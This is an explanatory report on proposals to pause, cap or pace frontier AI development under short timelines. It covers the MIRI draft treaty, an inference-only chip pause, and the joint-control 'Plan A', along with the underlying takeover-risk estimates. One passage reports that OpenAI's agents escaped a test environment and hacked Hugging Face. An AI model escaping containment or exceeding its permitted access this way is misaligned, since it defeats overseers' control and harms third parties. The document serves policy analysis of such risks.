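# Moratoria, emergency coordination and hard capability limits when superintelligence may come soon

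## What is a compressed timeline, and what is proposed in answer to it?

A compressed timeline is the expectation that either artificial superintelligence (ASI) or AI that automates AI research will arrive within a few years. ASI means AI that outperforms people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the companies trying to do so believe they could be close to automating AI research. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked for ways to stop or slow the work. Their proposals go by many names (pause, moratorium, prohibition, pacing), and people arguing about them often have different proposals in mind.

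A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train one by running software that repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. The first large training run is called pre-training, and later refinement is called post-training. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference. Many of the proposals would restrict training but leave inference mostly alone.

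Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. A five-month run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would use roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips reached 40 per cent of that speed. Many proposals start from compute because a regulator can count chips and months. But FLOP are only an indirect measure of capability, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations every year.

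Recursive self-improvement could make a fast schedule much faster. AI research consists largely of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and models already do some of this. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do all of it and build more capable successors without human involvement. How much that would speed things up depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which nobody knows. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If each new generation is no harder to develop than the last, the intervals are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. If each generation is also twice as hard to develop, the two effects cancel and the interval stays at twelve months.

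### Why a short timeline changes policy

Regulators develop most safety rules by learning from accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why and the regulator changes a rule, which makes the next aircraft safer. This works when society can survive each failure and has time to write the new rule before the next failure.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that regulators of advanced AI may not be able to rely on a company's past record, because a single failure could be irreversible. They would have to assess the risk in advance, while new algorithms and much stronger models keep changing what they are assessing. The group gives an example, though it is highly uncertain about the numbers, in which eighteen months separate AI that fully automates coding from AI that dominates top human experts at virtually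 all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent; a good regulatory regime might cut it to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to an average risk of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. Even if the 75 per cent figure is wrong, tightening the rules after a disaster would be too late if the disaster were irreversible.

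The speed of institutions is another problem. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel delivered a preliminary report in July 2026. That September, reporters asked Secretary-General António Guterres whether the following week's gathering of world leaders could also serve as a summit on AI's dangers, and he said there wasn't time to prepare one properly, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. This pace isn't slow by UN standards, but it is slow compared with an eighteen-month passage from automated coding to something near superintelligence.

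In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues for preparing early. The moment to intervene may not have come, the post argues, but once it does there will be no time left to build the means to do so. One can accept this while doubting that ASI is near, since a precaution can be worth taking before there are signs of danger.

A rule made before any harm occurs can only rest on a guess about that harm. Noahpinion, an economics blog, divides the case for pacing into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow progress is a good way to deal with those risks. Someone can accept the first two and still reject the third. The blog adds that slowing AI is not something to take lightly, and the delay would achieve nothing if the danger was never there.

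### How soon

Published dates for the relevant milestones lie decades apart, partly because they are dates for different things.

At the near end of the range, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's goal for its own product, so it is evidence of intent more than of likelihood. The same month, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers. According to Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take several months. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that many experts consider an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement) plausible within two years.

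The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and forecasters with strong records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. The definition is demanding because the AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

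These dates conflict less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, from the later system that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. OpenAI could hit its target in March 2028 and the experts could still be right about 2050 if automated research runs into limits that more researchers can't remove, such as scarce chips or slow experiments. Without such limits, the 2050 estimate is far too late. The disagreement is therefore about how much progress speeds up once AI does the research, which no one has yet observed. Until it is resolved, any policy adopted will have to work, or at least do tolerable damage, whichever side is right.

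### Stopping, capping, coordinating

The proposals fall into three families.

A moratorium forbids training or building AI above a stated level, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The AI Futures Project describes a crude version that it thinks the US government could impose with little preparation, which would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, also at Berkeley, described a far longer moratorium to Nautilus. Under their proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that are practical only for inference, which would sustain a halt for about ten years. They studied a case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can confirm that the other is doing so.

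A hard capability limit forbids any model above a set ceiling, however good its developer's safeguards, until someone with the authority raises the ceiling. Work below the ceiling can continue. The distinction between a capability limit and a moratorium isn't sharp, since a ban on training anything stronger than a named model is also a kind of ceiling. The useful difference is that a halt on training restricts the training itself, while a capability limit restricts what training may produce.

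Emergency coordination lets governments warn one another of serious AI incidents, share what they know and decide together what to do, but it does not by itself forbid anything. One example is the joint call that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing, systems for sharing incident reports, and a possible UN institution that would bring states together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds, though they did not set the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers, and the text does not outright propose a slowdown, as The Straits Times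 observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Pacing spans these families and is easily confused with stopping. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. A temporary pause is one way to do that, but the group also proposes ways to let development continue more slowly. For example, a government could reserve 70 per cent of each company's computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Or it could bar companies from using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ends.

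Given the disagreement over timelines, one advantage of the waiting period is that it has the most effect if AI speeds up AI research, because nine-month-old models are then far behind the newest ones. If progress stays gradual, old models are nearly as good as new ones and the rule makes little difference. The group therefore suggests that a sceptic about recursive self-improvement could agree to the rule because they would expect it to do very little.

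### Four public calls

The best-known demand for a moratorium is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

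More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Elon Musk signed early, but the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign, and many critics thought the proposed pause implausible, as Time reported. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "a terrible idea", according to Fortune (2023). No pause followed. Investment and deployment sped up instead, as Business Today (2025) noted.

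The institute's next big attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence, had no end date. The Bloomberg Government report *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The proposal is closer to a hard limit than to the 2023 pause because it leaves everything below superintelligence legal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and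 described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

The signatories were an unusual mix, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, five Nobel laureates, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatories. Musk, who had backed the 2023 pause, did not sign, and neither did the other technology executives whose views on superintelligence People Matters cited. The institute also released a US poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That stretches the result, because the poll found that 5 per cent supported the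 present state of unregulated development, which is a different question from whether people want a race.

People in the AI industry issued "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI software platform Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to brake, as The Decoder put it in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the appeal.

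A launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, thezvi counted 1,224. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request. Rank-and-file staff were less well represented. Andrew Trask divided the signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind.

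The signatories also agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Nate Soares, an outside critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge at once.

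OpenAI had made a similar statement before this endorsement. The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI as saying that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and replied, "That point is now." In July 2026, OpenAI responded to the new letter by saying it believed that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI, The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

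Two months later, in a joint statement of 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called on governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to begin negotiating a binding treaty. They also called on companies to stop developing, deploying and selling it, and on investors to pause their funding. The backers include members of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. The text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), and the count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's headline, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

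The moratorium would last until five conditions hold. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms. Companies would have to disclose safety spending, incidents and failed tests. Companies and their executives would have to face civil and criminal liability for failing to prevent harm. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that no one can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement. They would also have to put strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

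This is by far the broadest of the four calls. The 2023 letter left existing products alone, but a halt to deployment and sale would affect models that people already use. The signatories also define frontier AI by its potential for severe or widespread harm, so a model could qualify even if it were far from the most capable. Their case depends less on forecasts, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2050, or never, could sign. Besides the existential threat, they cite fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs, which they regard as present harms.

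Governments have not taken up the demand. As of October, both the United States and China had refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. Business Standard reported that in mid-September President Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced himself from the calls for a slowdown and said every company has to make sure its own technology is safe.

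## What would a global halt on frontier training forbid?

To meet September's demand for an immediate moratorium, a government would first have to decide what size of training run to forbid, which chips to count, who may inspect them and when the ban ends. Three groups have worked through these questions in detail. One wrote a treaty that bans large training runs. Another would stop factories from making the chips that such runs need. The third, the AI Futures Project, would let development continue slowly under the joint control of the United States and China. All three proposals would control AI largely through its hardware, as would a treaty proposed in 2023 by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. That treaty centered on a global compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model.

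### A ceiling below today's models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and be subject to inspection. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the same two thresholds and also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

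These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, and by 2025 about 30 had done so. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 5 × 10^26, is 500 times the limit. The treaty would therefore hold new training runs well below the present frontier. Companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't train many of them again. If the treaty didn't also ban large-scale post-training, a company could keep improving an old model for years.

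The proposed limit is low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think that guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the day the treaty takes effect will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount today. A limit this low would also block many models that nobody considers dangerous.

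A developer in the supervised band would report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and let the office's staff examine the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The office would then monitor the run and could pause it if the results were alarming. Inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved training methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The office could authorise specialised runs, such as medical ones.

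### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training would be hard to enforce unless someone could locate the chips, so the treaty would require owners to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

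An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a laboratory with 16 of them would get 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^22 FLOP would then take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take about five years.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
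| 10^22 FLOP (supervision begins) | 18 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 6 months | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (roughly Astra's scale) | 2,500 years | 4 years | 5 months |

The five years in the first column are why the cluster limit and the training ban belong together. Someone who stays under 16 chips can't break the ban in any useful time, so inspectors can leave small clusters alone and watch the large ones. With 1,280 chips, the laboratory could do 80 times as much computation in the same five years, but a facility worth about $40 million is harder to overlook.

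The 18-day figure is more worrying, because a small cluster that nobody monitors can enter the supervised band in that time. At that scale, regulators would learn of the training only if the owner reported it or if informants or investigators uncovered it. Within six months the same owner could also pass the limit on post-training, starting from the weights of one of several strong models already in circulation. Someone with half a million dollars who wanted to cheat would probably do it this way.

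The five-year figure also depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues base their own cost estimates on 50 per cent utilisation and eight-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast on an H100. Under those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. If a hundred owners of 16 chips each could link them over the internet without losing efficiency, the original five years would fall to 18 days. Linking distant chips does reduce efficiency, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that startups already pre-train models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

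### Why the treaty also restricts research

Restricting hardware does not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^23, and the laboratory's 16 chips could train it in under seven months. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

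Progress can also come in jumps, perhaps with little warning. The paper cites a study that credits one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, worth about two years of average progress. The paper also warns that a different approach from today's could succeed with far less computing power, and a limit in FLOP would not catch it.

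The draft therefore restricts research that would significantly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs. It also restricts research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and ways to manufacture them, since each would make the treaty harder to verify. The technical office would monitor some of this work, and signatories would prohibit the rest. Research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis would stay legal. MIRI cites the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone thought of it.

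The paper concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. States could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scientists would probably resist this part of the treaty most, but it is hard to drop because the limits on chips would then have to tighten every year.

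### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by unanimous consent. Under the proposal, the council would not need to add members quickly, because a small council can change the rules faster. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and adjust definitions, including the thresholds, subject to a veto by council members. The body's director-general could change a key threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Fundamental amendments would need consensus, and a conference would review the treaty every three years.

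That arrangement is sensible in a field where a new method can make a number obsolete in a month. It is less reassuring about violations by the two founders, the United States and China, because if the council acts only by consensus, neither can lose a vote on its own conduct. Between those two countries, the treaty would depend mainly on what their intelligence services could detect, and it expressly commits both to using those services for verification.

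A halt also depends on countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and it would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside. Signatories would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those enforcing the ban on outsiders, but they would not have to take such measures themselves.

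Those measures begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If they fail, or in an emergency, the draft permits targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing ASI. The attacker would have to give its reasons publicly, minimise other damage and stop once the work stopped, and the council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger would consider force anyway, and that a treaty gives them other options. The threat would deter a nuclear power much less, and the draft's only special provision for such a state is to make it one of the founders.

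A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build ASI, and the departing state would be required to cooperate. A great power that has just decided to resume AI development seems unlikely to hand over the means to do so. The notice period would still give the others a warning, if the departing state respected it.

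### Changing the chips instead

The draft treaty leaves the world's AI chips in existence, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge is a weakness. A country that openly broke the treaty would already own the chips it needed, so its breakout time, the time it would need to reach the forbidden capability, might be short. If governments had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* makes the case for scrapping both the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues chose the milder course because it would let people keep using existing models.

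A newer proposal, the "hardwired" pause, is meant to secure a long breakout time while keeping the existing models. The computer scientist David Krueger and about 25 other researchers, including Fithian and Holliday of Berkeley, published it as a working paper in early October 2026. During this halt of about ten years, factories would switch to "inference-only" chips. Krueger (2026) explains in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that these chips could only run approved models, so anyone who stole or smuggled one could not use it to advance the frontier.

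During training, a chip runs the model on an example, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and writes a slightly different value for every weight. It repeats this many times, and thousands of chips must keep exchanging their results. During inference, the chip reads the weights without changing them. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs.

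The most drastic version builds the weights into the chip. A Toronto company, Taalas, already sells something like this. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, its first product, the HC1, permanently etches Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, into a chip of 815 square millimetres. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared, but the product shows that a manufacturer can fix a finished model in silicon and run it.

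It doesn't yet show that this can be done with a frontier model. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and one with a trillion would need about 125 chips at the HC1's density. The speed may not carry over either. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a chip with fixed weights doesn't have to fetch them, but it still has to move the model's intermediate results, such as its running record of the conversation, which has to be stored in ordinary writable memory.

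The HC1's writable memory also has room for adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Adapters make the chip far more useful because without them an owner could not correct flaws found after manufacture. But someone with a few training-capable chips could also train an adapter and load it. Whether this matters depends on how much an adapter can add to the model's capabilities, and a regulator would need a rule for adapters.

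A more flexible chip could run any model on an approved list. The approval check would have to be strong, because much of modern post-training consists of letting a model attempt a task many times, which is inference, and then adjusting its weights according to the results. If an inference-only chip accepted arbitrary weights, a developer could do most of this work on it and use a smaller number of training chips for the adjustments. A chip that refuses unapproved weights would prevent this, because the weights change after every round.

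There is also an economic argument for the change. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing with Fithian and Holliday in Mint, notes that chips built for one model are unattractive today because companies replace their frontier models so often. A pause on new models would remove that problem, so the policy would help create a market for the chips it depends on.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

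The plan needs control over chip production, which is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Mint notes that shipping one lithography machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, which makes smuggling unlikely. It also lists refined rare earths and high-purity quartz among the materials that come from only a few places.

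PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt, reports in *Building the Pause Button* that ASML's chipmaking machines cost $200 million each and have remote off switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The group concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". The switches would stop the production of new chips but would not affect those already in data centres.

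China has tried harder than any other country to build the whole chip supply chain domestically. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. The plan assumes that China wants to pause too. He thinks the supplier countries could slow China down a great deal if it refused, though a determined superpower might eventually build its own chain.

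Chip production might not stay concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that new chips would become much harder to track if production spread to more places, and it mentions a speculative way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. For now, it considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could halt production of AI chips and let production of phone chips continue, since the two are notably different. Under the hardwired pause, however, factories would keep making AI chips in bulk, so inspectors would have to examine the circuits of each design, rather than just count chips, to confirm that it can't train a model.

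### The old chips and the ten years

Chips that can train AI models would remain in use for some time after their production stopped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a new kind of chip takes years to develop and that replacing the installed ones takes even longer. So a pause that began tomorrow would depend on inspection at first, much as the MIRI treaty would, and only gradually on the new chips.

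The old chips would wear out in the meantime, but perhaps more slowly than current estimates suggest. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, and cites a Google architect who thinks chips under normal AI workloads survive one to two years, three at most. Part of the estimate reflects replacement by better chips, and no better training chips would arrive during a pause. Owners would also have good reason to run their old chips gently, so some could still work in the fourth year. A cheat could leave chips switched off in a warehouse, where they would wear out more slowly than the chips honest owners were using.

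A census of AI chips would therefore matter a lot. Fithian expects it to succeed because the chips are expensive capital goods that leave records when companies buy them, sell them and write them off against tax. Krueger reports that, by the team's analysis, governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

Suppose that is right and, for illustration, that the world has ten million such chips. The missing 0.1 per cent would be 10,000 chips. As the table above shows, a hidden fleet of that size would need about four years to repeat a run on Astra's scale, and longer to get clearly beyond it. The same fleet would break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The hardwired pause can tolerate a few lost chips because it is meant to stop anyone from advancing the frontier, whereas the MIRI treaty tries to hold training far below the frontier and can tolerate hardly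 any. For this reason, Scher and colleagues insist that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

The claim that the pause could last a decade or more depends on violations having to be this large. The Mint paper argues that to train a model significantly beyond Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Meanwhile, the legal stock of training chips would shrink. The paper adds that the United States and China would be in a repeated game, in which a state that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later year.

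That last argument is weaker than it looks, because repeated games reward patience only if there is another round. A government that believed the first superintelligence would settle the contest for good might not care how its rival behaved afterwards. The paper acknowledges that large gains could tempt states to defect and that leaders in both countries may lack patience. Its case relies more on the physical obstacles, but these weaken as training becomes more efficient, and the paper says that the length of the pause depends on how fast that happens. If efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate that MIRI uses, a run that would take the 10,000 hidden chips four years today would take them about five months in two years' time. A decade-long pause is believable if research on training methods also slows down, which a ban on hardware alone does not guarantee.

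### Plan A: development under joint control

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a recommendation written as a story. It aims to delay superintelligence instead of stopping it completely. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, which delays it to 2040. The group calls this plausible enough to aim for but does not claim that it will happen.

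The agreement comes about because the US government finds that it cannot control events while the race continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s. Analysts keep telling the US government that China will carry on if the US slows down alone. The only solution is a joint regulatory regime, which both governments come to want. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives each side time to become confident that its systems are safe, without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

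In the scenario, the two governments make the deal in 2029. They then hold AI at about the level of top human experts during the first half of the 2030s, and pause there until 2040 to improve their AI safety methods. Research continues throughout on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and on controlling systems that might be misaligned. Companies would share far more about their work than they do now, so that each government could see what the other's developers had learned.

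Even under this slowdown, AI could spread widely and economic output might double every year, a scenario that the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses in the Semafor interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he said. He calls the plan the least bad one he knows of. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised it and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The plan would be a strange safety measure, since it would deliberately advance AI to the level of the best human experts and then ask two rival governments to hold it there for years.

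The same group has proposed a way to gain time for the negotiations. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15 per cent of their computing power to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and argue that governments should use it to set up a more durable regime. They name Plan A and the MIRI agreement as candidates.

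### What would stay legal, and who would decide

The three designs differ less for people who only use AI than their advocates' arguments suggest. These people could keep using today's models under all three, and under Plan A they would also get better ones, up to the ceiling the governments set.

Developers would notice a larger difference. Suppose a company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for Astra. MIRI's treaty would forbid the run because it is 50 times over the limit. Under the hardwired pause, nobody would sell the company suitable chips any more, and its remaining old ones would be under supervision. The Mint paper suggests that states could create scientific preserves, internationally governed sites where researchers might use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Plan A might allow the company's model if it stayed below the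 joint ceiling.

The hardwired pause would hardly affect a university group with 16 chips and an idea for a more efficient training method because, even according to the proposal, a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. MIRI's proposal would not restrict the group's chips but might prohibit its training method.

All three give the decisive role to the United States and China. Supplier countries also have some power, because the indispensable machines, mirrors and factories are in the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. The treaty would be difficult to run without their help, but MIRI's draft doesn't give them a seat on the council from the start. It would let the council add states with particular leverage over AI development, which could include some of these suppliers.

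Companies would lose control over the pace of development but might gain power over prices, since the developers of existing frontier models would face no new competitors. According to Mint, these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. MIRI's limits would protect incumbents in the same way. Plan A might protect them less, since companies could still improve their products and the plan aims to spread AI widely.

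### How a halt would end

One objection to a halt that may last decades is that it would be hard to end. Emergency powers are easy to prolong, and people would blame officials who lifted the ban if something then went wrong, but few would blame them for the benefits lost by extending it.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and have reached a consensus on methods that work for ASI. By then there should also be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want a treaty that can last. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that governments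 can end a long halt early if the work goes well.

The treaty does have an exit plan, but much of the criticism that it lacks one still holds. It leaves the details open, and "consensus" among scientists is a poor trigger unless someone decides whose opinion counts and how much dissent to tolerate. A council would have to agree unanimously to end the halt. If China thought the conditions had been met and the United States did not, the halt would continue until one of them gave its 12 months' notice of withdrawal. A country could lawfully end the halt against its partner's wishes only by abandoning the whole regime.

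To meet the conditions, researchers would also have to establish that their methods work for systems much stronger than any they were allowed to build. They could study the existing frontier models, which are far above the treaty's limit, and may learn a great deal from them, but people disagree about whether those lessons would hold for superintelligence. Some therefore hope to use somewhat stronger AI to solve alignment, and argue that a short pause would then be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve it, and that a system strong enough to do so might be too dangerous to trust with the task.

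Plan A takes the opposite side of that dispute. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls for a treaty that slows the race while still advancing research on aligning and controlling AI. Governments would learn from systems at the level of top experts before anyone built stronger ones. This should produce better evidence than decades of work on older models if those systems behave well enough to study, but if they don't, Plan A creates the danger that the MIRI treaty is meant to prevent. The 2040 date comes from the story, and real governments would still have to agree that they were ready.

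In Mint, Holliday and his colleagues derive the hardwired pause's ten years differently, from how long a pause could hold. They leave policymakers to decide whether one is desirable. Holliday called it "temporary but durable" in his interview with Nautilus, but their co-author Krueger goes further and calls for an indefinite moratorium, so people can evidently agree on the mechanism without agreeing on when to end the pause. The end would at least be slow and visible, because most of the old training chips would be gone by then and factories would need time to produce new ones. A government that wanted to resume would have to start building well before it could train anything larger than Astra.

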